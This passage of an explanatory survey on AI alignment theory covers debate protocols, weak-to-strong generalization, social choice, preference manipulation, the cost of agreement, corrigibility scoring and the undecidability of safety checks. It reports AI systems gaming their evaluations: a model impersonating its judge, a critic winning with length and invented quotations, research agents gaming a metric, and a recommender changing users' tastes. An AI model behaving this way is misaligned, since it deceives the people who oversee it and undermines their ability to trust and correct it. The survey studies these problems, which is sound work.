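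If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable at all *d* levels of the debate, an honest Alice can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Against a dishonest Alice, Bob can hold her average earnings to

(her probability of answering correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

with an amount of work that grows with 1/η². He can do this even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. When a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer mistake. The theorem originally rested on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

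These guarantees may require a great deal of work. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, honesty is guaranteed to earn only about one four-millionth of a point. For that reward to be detectable, η must be even smaller, which multiplies the bound on Bob's work by more than 10 trillion. The protocol takes less effort than writing everything out only when ρ is much smaller than *q*, the number of subclaims at each level. But Bob's work also grows with 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

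### Debate between language models

The theorems describe what perfect players would do, not what trained models learn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. This comparison makes debate look good because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In some of those experiments, the debaters could also quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text.

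Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Hearing the critic as well as the solver improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Five pairings are too few to establish that rule. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

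A judge used for training must also withstand a model that is learning to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside it kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

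The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. It invented quotations when the judge was weakened, though letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, even though the debates were about mathematics, where every answer was clearly right or wrong.

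### Learning from a teacher who is often wrong

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn a task properly from a weak supervisor's flawed labels. It might, if it already understands the task and the labels only have to show it which task is meant. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure is

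performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to training by human feedback.

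A student that copies its teacher perfectly does no better than the teacher, so more training can hurt. In a small mathematical model, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) found that a student with 75 labelled examples did no better than its teacher, while one with 2,000 did better. With 20,000, the student first improved and then got worse. New conditions can also remove the benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on 19 kinds of corrupted picture, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them.

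One response is to keep the gap between teacher and student small. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. Burns and colleagues had tried using a series of models of intermediate size, each training the next larger one, which helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting people's preferences.

The paper also warns that its experiments may be easier than the real problem. The large models' pretraining data included a great deal of human-level work, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate the errors of a smaller model.

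The largest recent gain came from AI agents doing the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent a week improving existing methods on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Anthropic says the agents also gamed the measure in ways it hadn't anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents could improve quickly because a server scored their attempts using correct answers, which nobody has for work that people cannot check.

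## Whose values should a system follow when it serves many people?

Scalable oversight assumes that there is a right answer for the judge to find. When a system serves several people who want different things, even a judge who knew exactly what each person wanted wouldn't know what the system should do. The delivery robot example had this problem on a small scale, since the owner and the lodger valued the vase differently. Social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine individual preferences into a decision, is much older than AI alignment and has produced several results that apply to it.

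### Three people and one robot

Suppose a household robot has a free hour in which it can cook, clean or garden. Three people share it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cook | Clean | Garden |
| Ben | Clean | Garden | Cook |
| Cleo | Garden | Cook | Clean |

Ann and Cleo prefer cooking to cleaning, Ann and Ben prefer cleaning to gardening, and Ben and Cleo prefer gardening to cooking. Whichever task the robot does, two of the three people would prefer the same other task. The robot could hold a vote between two tasks, then another between the winner and the third. But the task left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

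Such cycles are not inevitable. Of the 216 possible combinations of three people's rankings, only 12 produce one. But a general rule has to do something in those cases too, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every possible rule has some such defect. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions that no such rule can meet together:

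- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the result also puts *x* above *y*.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of *x* and *y* in the result depends only on how people order *x* and *y*.

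Majority voting violates social ordering. The Borda count, which here gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, violates independence. In the example, each task gets 3 points. If Ben comes to prefer gardening to cleaning, cooking still has 3 points but cleaning drops to 2. Cooking now beats cleaning, although nobody has changed how they rank those two tasks against each other.

Großmann cites a 2018 argument by Eckersley, based on impossibility results of this kind, that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. The argument leaves room for compromise and for some rules to be better than others. A system with a narrow task may never encounter the combinations of preferences that cause the problem. For example, if three people are choosing a room temperature, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, a majority will prefer the middle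 person's favourite to any alternative. A general-purpose system can't assume that preferences will be this orderly.

The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. Suppose the robot has learned how much each task is worth to each person:

| | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleo | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

Cleaning has the highest total, and there is no cycle. But if we doubled all of Cleo's numbers, the totals would become 26, 19 and 22, and cooking would win. Every choice she makes for herself would stay the same, so we can't tell from her behaviour which scale is right. We could give everyone the same range from 0 to 10, but that would treat someone who hardly cares what the robot does like someone who depends on it. Comparing strengths of preference therefore avoids Arrow's theorem by adding a judgement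 about how to compare people.

### When principals hold different beliefs

Adding up weighted utilities has a theorem in its favour. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from a result by the economist John Harsanyi. If two principals have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

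*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

for some fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the principals' utilities. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be.

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can be inefficient when beliefs differ. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't offer them this because, whatever the cake's color, it splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to her if her weight is higher, and gives it all to Bob if her weight is lower.

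Their main theorem describes what an efficient robot does. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs assigned to what the robot has since observed:

weight of principal *j* ∝ *w*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ(observations).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets all of it. The weights can shift much further over time. If the two disagree in the same way about each of ten cakes and seven turn out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 9⁴ = 6,561 times Bob's. A system that adjusted weights this way for years could end up working almost entirely for the people whose initial beliefs had predicted events best.

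The bet is efficient only because each person expects to gain according to their own beliefs, and they can't both be right. It always produces 30 units of utility in total, while splitting the cake always produces 40. If Alice and Bob came to agree that both colours were equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and both would prefer to split. Critch and Russell therefore assume that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They hope attractive terms would persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. But such an agreement would last only if the losers still honoured it once the bets were settled.

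### How reward learning handles disagreement

Developers who train language models on human feedback already combine many people's preferences. The standard reward model assumes that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)),

where *r* is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training chooses the rewards that make the collected comparisons most likely. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that the method suits people who are all estimating the same truth with some noise. When people have different values, it acts as a voting rule, and researchers can examine it like any other.

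If the model can assign any reward to any answer, and everyone compares every pair, the model ranks answers by the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. Y gets 7 points and X gets 6, although a majority prefers X to each of the others. Because the Borda count violates independence, the order of two answers can also depend on which other answers the developers included in the data.

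Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the answer, which restricts the rankings they can produce. Ge and colleagues study linear models, in which each feature has a weight and the reward is the weighted sum. They test whether training methods satisfy two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, *a* gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. They prove that the Bradley–Terry method violates both axioms, as does any method in a broad family that penalises disagreement with raters by a convex function.

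Their counterexample uses six answers with two features. Call the features detail and clarity, and take these values:

| Answer | *a* | *a′* | *b* | *b′* | *c* | *c′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

Two-thirds of the raters value detail and clarity equally. The rest want as little detail as possible and ignore clarity. Both groups prefer *c′* to *c*, but the best-fitting reward function ranks *c* higher. It gives about 0.46 points per unit of detail and 0.02 per unit of clarity, so *c′* scores about −0.004 and *c* scores 0. The fit depends mostly on the large differences between the other answers, and ranking *c* and *c′* in the wrong order barely worsens it.

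The error here is tiny, and large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) consider the result more relevant to training on a short list of written principles, with each principle acting as a voter. One answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. They prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. It does hold for linear models, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions and the differences are equally large. Better-designed training data might help, although majority consistency can fail even then.

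Ge and colleagues propose a different voting rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each answer by how many others it beats in majority votes. It then picks the highest-scoring answer that a linear model could put first without overriding a unanimous preference, and fills the remaining places in the same way. The rule runs in polynomial time, but it needs the majority's preference for every pair of answers, and real raters compare only a few pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that accepts partial data and cyclic majorities, and violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. Neither axiom protects a minority with far more at stake than the majority.

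### Why people gain by misleading the robot

In an assistance game with one person, she has an incentive to teach the robot well because she and the robot share a reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people with different rewards. The robot tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum, but each person cares only about their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

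Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that three people seem to want. If they want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, it chooses 21. But if the third person acts as though she wanted 37, the average is 25, which is what she wants. The same trick works against a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function whose best policy matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a person can calculate the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent this. In the earlier paper's experiment, on a 5 × 6 grid, an honest demonstration was best for a person whose goals overlapped with the other person's, but a misleading one did better when they had no goals in common.

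The robot could remove the incentive to exaggerate by choosing the median temperature instead of the average, but this works only because the options lie on a line. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, any rule with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator sometimes rewards a person for misreporting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of exaggeration. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and in less than 24 hours pranksters made it mix racist comments into its posts by sending it many extreme messages.

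People have less reason to lie about their preferences when they have to live with what they demonstrate. Someone who cooks a meal they dislike to mislead the robot still has to eat it. Fickinger and colleagues calculate the effect for a vote among three people with three options. When people only announce their votes, a third of all possible preferences give a person some reason to lie. When each person also experiences the option they vote for, and this matters as much to them as the robot's choice, the share falls to a ninth. If the demonstrations matter enough, honesty is always best. But if a robot watches for a week and then acts for years, the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, so this protection weakens as the robot takes on more work.

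Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little for a robot to find the option with the highest total value. Suppose one person values options A, B and C at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and another values them at 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. Option B has a total value of 0.9, while A and C each total 0.55. But each person always demonstrates their own favourite, so the robot never sees anyone choose B. If it served only one person, knowing her favourite would be enough.

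### Measuring disagreement and dividing people into groups

If no system can satisfy everyone, it would help to know how far apart people and systems are. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population have conflicting goals. They calculate it separately for each area of life, and can also take account of how much the members care. A pair then contributes

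*c* × √(*w*₁*w*₂),

where *c* is the probability that their goals conflict, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the importance each assigns to the area, from 0 to 1.

One case has three agents: a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, which is reasonably compatible with the shop's interest in profit, and each pair of agents has a conflict of 0.1. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying but the recommender's goal is to maximise the bill, so the conflict between them is 0.9. Misalignment is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, an average of 0.26.

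This captures how the same agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. But the researchers chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so the scores largely reflect their own judgement. The measure also doesn't account for power. If 1,000 identical customers replace the one, the recommender still works against every one of them, but the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.002 because nearly every random pair now consists of two customers who agree.

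Other researchers try to learn people's values in more detail before reconciling them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use demonstrations and comparisons to learn what a value means in a particular setting and how much weight each person gives it. For example, two people may both put safety first but disagree about which road is safe. The researchers tested their method in simulations of firefighting and route choice, but not yet on the values of real people.

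*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) looks for several agreements instead of one. A software agent represents each person, starting from that person's values and with a limit on how far it will concede. Each agent repeatedly moves towards others whose values are close enough to its own, while its original values pull it back. A link between two agents breaks if the distance between them exceeds either one's limit. Agents that stay linked settle on shared values. The process doesn't need a central computer to collect everyone's data.

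The researchers applied this to the views of 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. With the strictest limits, the agents formed 45 groups, many with a single member. Looser limits produced 8 groups, then 3, then 1. Among the 8 groups, one's top choice was for the municipality to become the country's supplier of sustainable energy, and another ranked that option last.

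The limits came from the spread of the data, since nobody had asked the participants how far they would compromise. Dividing people into groups also works best when each group can have its own system, as with personal assistants. A municipality deciding whether to become the national energy supplier has to make one choice for everyone. Even where separate systems are possible, they may conflict with each other.

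### Systems that change what people want

A person's preferences can also differ from one year to the next, and an AI system may be the cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. The model is

⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩,

with states *S*, actions *A* and transition probabilities *T* as before. Θ is a set of possible ways for a person to value things, and each member θ has its own reward function *R*_θ. The system's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

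Suppose a video service can show a user either documentaries or angry political clips for ten days. Two days of clips are enough to change her tastes. She would rate each day as follows:

| | By her original tastes | By her changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| A day of documentaries | 6 | 2 |
| A day of clips | 1 | 9 |

If the service adds up the ratings she gives at the time, ten days of documentaries earn 60. Ten days of clips earn 74, from two days rated 1 and eight rated 9, so the service changes her tastes. Her original self would have given all ten days of clips only 10, whereas her changed self would give them 90 and the documentaries 20. The service therefore has two principals with opposed preferences, and its own actions determine which one rates it.

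The 2024 paper finds that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence of this kind. Developers could tie the system to the user's original values, but then it would also resist changes she might welcome, such as learning to enjoy difficult music. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that systems should adapt as values evolve. To do this safely, a system would need to distinguish changes that people reached for themselves from changes it had induced. Großmann raises the same concern for whole societies, where everyday contact with AI might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. Public approval would then be weaker evidence that the systems were serving people well.

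### Can a fair procedure replace agreement?

People who disagree about values might still agree on a fair way to decide. In his talk *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) argues that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes. He rejects two common targets, human intentions and the rule that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, because both give too little guidance when a system affects many parties and neither accounts for the need to justify the system's operation to the people it affects. A fair process could also produce different principles for different contexts, such as a medical assistant and a newsfeed.

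Großmann replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People also disagree about which processes are fair. AI & Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. Suppose Ann's claim on the robot's time is twice as strong as Ben's. If the stronger claim always wins, Ben never gets the robot, whereas a lottery weighted by strength gives it to him a third of the time. Both rules treat equal claims equally, but Ann and Ben may disagree about which is fairer. According to a summary by MINT (2025), a research group that studies the ethics of AI, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov find that crowdsourcing, training by human feedback and written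 constitutions all lack political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality.

People with opposed values often accept the same procedure, even though the objection shows that no procedure is neutral. Voters who lose an election usually accept the result, partly because they may win the next one and can campaign to change the rules. LaCroix similarly wants institutions through which affected communities can contest and reshape a system's objectives. This makes the fair-process view more plausible for systems that people can still correct or replace. It gives much less support to a single decision that permanently fixes a system's values, because the losers could not change the outcome later.

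## How fast do the costs of reaching and proving alignment grow?

Even with a fair procedure, people have to tell the system and each other what they think, and somebody has to check that the system acts on it. Both jobs are easy for one robot in one room. Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, can estimate how much more work they take with more values, more people and a more complex environment.

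### Talking until everyone agrees

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs can't agree to disagree. If their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages people need to get close to agreement. Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended this line of work to alignment. His framework has four main quantities:

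- *M* is the number of tasks. Each task has an objective *f*, which gives every possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1.
- *N* is the number of agents, some human and some artificial. Each starts with its own prior beliefs and some private information about which state is the true one.
- ε is how close any two agents' estimates of *f* must come.
- δ is the acceptable probability that they fail to come that close.

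The size of the state space, *D*, also matters. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what it hears.

Suppose a robot and its owner are estimating how bad it would be to move a vase. The robot can see that the shelf is unsteady, and the owner knows whether the vase is an heirloom. The robot expects her to say 0.5, but she says 0.9. It can now rule out every state in which she would have said 0.5.

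Nayebi's proof that such conversations end has three steps.

1. The agents refine their knowledge. They speak in an order that carries news to everyone, so unless they already agree, somebody learns something within about *N* messages. An agent can divide *D* states into finer groups at most *D* − 1 times. All the learning that *N* agents can do therefore takes about *N*²*D* messages.
2. They build a common prior. By this point, their beliefs are compatible with a single shared starting point, and they adopt it.
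3. They converge. With a shared prior, each further surprise moves an estimate up or down by about ε, with no tendency in either direction. Estimates have to stay between 0 and 1, so this can't go on for much longer than 1/ε² steps. Making sure that every pair of agents agrees raises the cost to about *N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

With *M* tasks, the agents repeat all this *M* times and divide the permitted failure probability among the tasks. Apart from constant factors, the number of messages is at most

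*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The following table shows the two terms for one task and two agents, with ε and δ both set to 0.1:

| Yes-or-no features of the world | States, *D* | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.28 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 4.2 million | 1.28 million |
| 30 | 1 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.28 million |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 1.28 million |

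Each extra feature doubles the first term. The second term depends on the number of agents and tasks, and going from two agents to ten increases it to 100 billion.

### How much of this cost is unavoidable?

These figures are upper bounds. They show that one method succeeds within that many messages, and a better method might need far fewer. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which says that for some objectives and priors, every possible method needs on the order of

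*MN*² log(1/ε) bits.

Nayebi concludes from this that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. But with 1,000 values, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives only 66 million bits, or about 8 megabytes. A million values would need about 8 gigabytes, far less than the text used to train language models. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if *M* is astronomically large. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state, but a single human value, such as a rule against breaking other people's things, usually covers a great many states.

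The lower bound doesn't contain *D*, so it leaves open whether a richer world must make agreement harder. The revised paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), keeps this general bound and adds another for a narrower class of methods:

*MN*² [*D*ν + log(1/ε)] bits,

where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. For two agents, one task, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 420 bits with 10 features and 5 × 10²⁹ with 100.

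This result covers agents that establish a common prior in one particular way and whose messages shift beliefs only gradually, so that each bit changes the odds between two states by a limited factor. Nayebi considers this limit realistic because people seldom change their minds abruptly. But it excludes plain statements of fact such as "The vase is an heirloom," which takes one bit and rules out half the states completely. An agent that could see all 100 features could report them in 100 such bits, and the others would agree at once if they trusted it.

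The framework also leaves out the conflicts that make social choice hard, because all the agents use the same objective for each task and can disagree only about the facts. The three people who shared the household robot agreed on the facts and still wanted different things, and no number of messages about the state of the house would have changed that. Nayebi's costs are therefore in addition to the problem of choosing whose values count.

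### Agents with limited time

The agents so far had unlimited time to compute. Nayebi also considers agents that must estimate by sampling and whose messages contain some noise. To interpret a message, such an agent samples many situations the sender could be in and works out what the sender would have said in each. The sender's message also depended on earlier messages, so the samples branch repeatedly, and the time Nayebi's method needs grows exponentially with *D*.

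In his example, two agents with a common prior discuss one task and have to come within half the scale of each other, half of the time. They must also reason in a way that an observer would find hard to tell from ideal reasoning. The method could take a number of steps with 19 trillion digits. This is another upper bound, and it reflects the steps needed to imitate ideal reasoners. It doesn't show that ordinary agents need nearly that many to reach rough agreement.

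Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods that rely on such sampling. If two agents' priors differ by ν, and the difference concerns a rare state, they may need about 1/ν random samples to notice it. A disagreement about a one-in-a-million event can therefore take a million samples to find, which is a real obstacle to safety testing. To make the cost exponential in *D*, though, the proof sets ν to about *e*^−*D*. With only 10 features, that is a probability of roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵, too small for the event ever to happen in practice.

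The paper concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem more clearly supports the paper's practical advice to concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of sampling all situations evenly. A tester who suspects a particular rare situation can construct it and run one test instead of a million. But the tester has to think of that situation first, just as the owner of the delivery robot had to think of each fragile object.

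On this account, alignment is feasible when there are few objectives, when the task has structure the agents can exploit, and when the agents can remember the conversation and model each other. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi suggested using a small set of values for each setting, such as coding, or a small set that nearly everyone accepts.

### A short list of values that keeps people in control

Nayebi's candidate for such a list is corrigibility, which means accepting correction. In 2015 Soares and colleagues set out five requirements. The agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to get itself shut down, creates only successors that also comply, and otherwise does its job. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), an agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in order of priority:

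1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a version of attainable utility preservation, the side-effect penalty based on extra goals.
5. The task reward, which has a fixed maximum and minimum.

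The weights have to be far enough apart that the agent never gains by sacrificing a higher-ranked score for lower-ranked ones. Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible action lowers the fourth score by at least 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval loses 2 × 34 = 68 points. The agent can't gain on switch access, because waiting already earns the maximum there. It could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 67, so it always waits.

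Nayebi's agent waits however confident it is, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which waited only while it was unsure what the human wanted. In the file-deletion game, the best assistant bypassed the user half the time. Nayebi's agent would always ask, and its task reward would lead it to report truthfully which type of code it had seen. The user could then choose correctly in every case, raising the expected payoff from 7/4 to 2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that shutdown commands need strict priority over every other task.

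The guarantee for a single decision is easy to prove because the scores directly reward the desired behaviour. It is harder to train a system that has these scores as its goals. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the scores accurately, but that problem includes proxies that fail under strong optimisation and agents that learn the wrong goal. A true but selective message also gets the full truthfulness score, so an agent with a faulty task reward might win approval by leaving out information.

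For a series of *T* decisions, Nayebi proves that

probability of any failure ≤ ε × *C* × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)).

Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning, *C* depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount factor. The bound grows linearly with the error but exponentially with the number of decisions. The theorem also requires each safety margin to be larger than 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is now the largest total score the agent can earn in one step. The conditions on the weights make *B* more than five times the smallest margin, so γ must be below 1/11. The agent must therefore value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, while reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor of about 0.99. After ten decisions, the sum in the formula exceeds 2.5 billion, so the bound is useful only if the errors are correspondingly tiny.

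The multi-step guarantee that people will benefit is even weaker, because as stated it applies only if every safe step earns the highest possible task reward. Both limits may come from the method of proof, since the safety scores concern one step at a time and shouldn't need heavy discounting. Until somebody finds a better proof, the guarantee is much more convincing for single decisions than for long projects. It also covers successors only because the theorem assumes that every new agent inherits the same five scores.

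### Why no checker works on every program

Even if someone builds a corrigible agent, its users still need to know that it is corrigible. The most ambitious solution would be a program that can determine whether any other program is safe.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist even for a much simpler question, whether a given program ever stops. If a checker always answered this question correctly, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to itself, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be correct.

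Deciding whether an agent is safe is at least as hard as deciding whether a program stops. For any program *P*, we can build an agent that runs *P* and then does something catastrophic if *P* stops. The agent is safe exactly when *P* never stops, so a perfect safety checker could decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Nayebi uses this argument to prove that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It shows that no procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none do.

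Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assume that it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it strictly would require simulating those programs to find out whether they cause harm, which is impossible in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends such results to systems that modify themselves, and treats a system as misaligned if it violates the standard on even one input.

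These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "I can't tell" and is otherwise right. Someone who ran only the programs such a checker approved would never run an unsafe one. The theorems don't establish how many useful programs it would fail to approve, which is what matters in practice.

Designers can also avoid programs whose running time is unlimited. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. Checking it against a precise standard over a finite set of inputs is therefore possible in principle, though it could take far too long. The paper suggests adding a judge program after the network and returning a harmless default answer whenever the judge rejects an output. This guarantees that every output satisfies the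 judge, but the paper notes that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A learned judge would bring back the blind spots that a strong optimiser can find.

Limiting the time span helps less than Nayebi claims. He says that checking an agent over a short, fixed number of steps takes only polynomial time if the checker can use random samples, but his definition of safety requires the probability of a violation in that period to be exactly zero. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Deciding whether this agent is perfectly safe means deciding whether any values satisfy the formula, which is an NP-complete problem and so is not believed to be solvable in polynomial time. Sampling can show that violations are rare, but 95% confidence that they occur less than once in a million runs requires about three million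 independent runs without one.

### What is hard about neural networks

Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that today's language models have limited memory and precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The obstacle is instead the time needed to check them. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given combination of active and inactive units, the network's output is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations.

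Checking whether a network of this kind can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, and no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in the original proofs, repaired the result, and showed that the problem is hard even for single-layer networks. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that checking simple properties can take an exponential amount of memory for one idealised type of transformer, the design behind language models.

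Agarwal argues that no checking procedure can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never approves a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

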